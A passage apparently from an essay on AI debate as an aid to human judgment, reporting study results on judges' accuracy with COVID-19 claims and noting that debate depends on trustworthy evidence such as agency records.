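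Those judges had no stake in the stories and no prior opinions about them. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, on which many people had strong opinions. Judges who heard two AI systems argue were about ten percentage points more accurate overall than judges who heard from one. The improvement was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics, who were more likely to have misjudged the claims at first. A gain of 4.7 points would raise a group's accuracy from 0.46 to just above one half, but a group that started at 0.45 would remain just below it.

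Debate also needs evidence that the judge can trust. Khan's debaters argued about a complete story, and software could check every quotation against it. In a debate about a benefits agency, both sides would depend on the records the agency kept and chose to release. If the agency had never counted the wrongful refusals that nobody appealed, neither AI system could tell voters how many there were.
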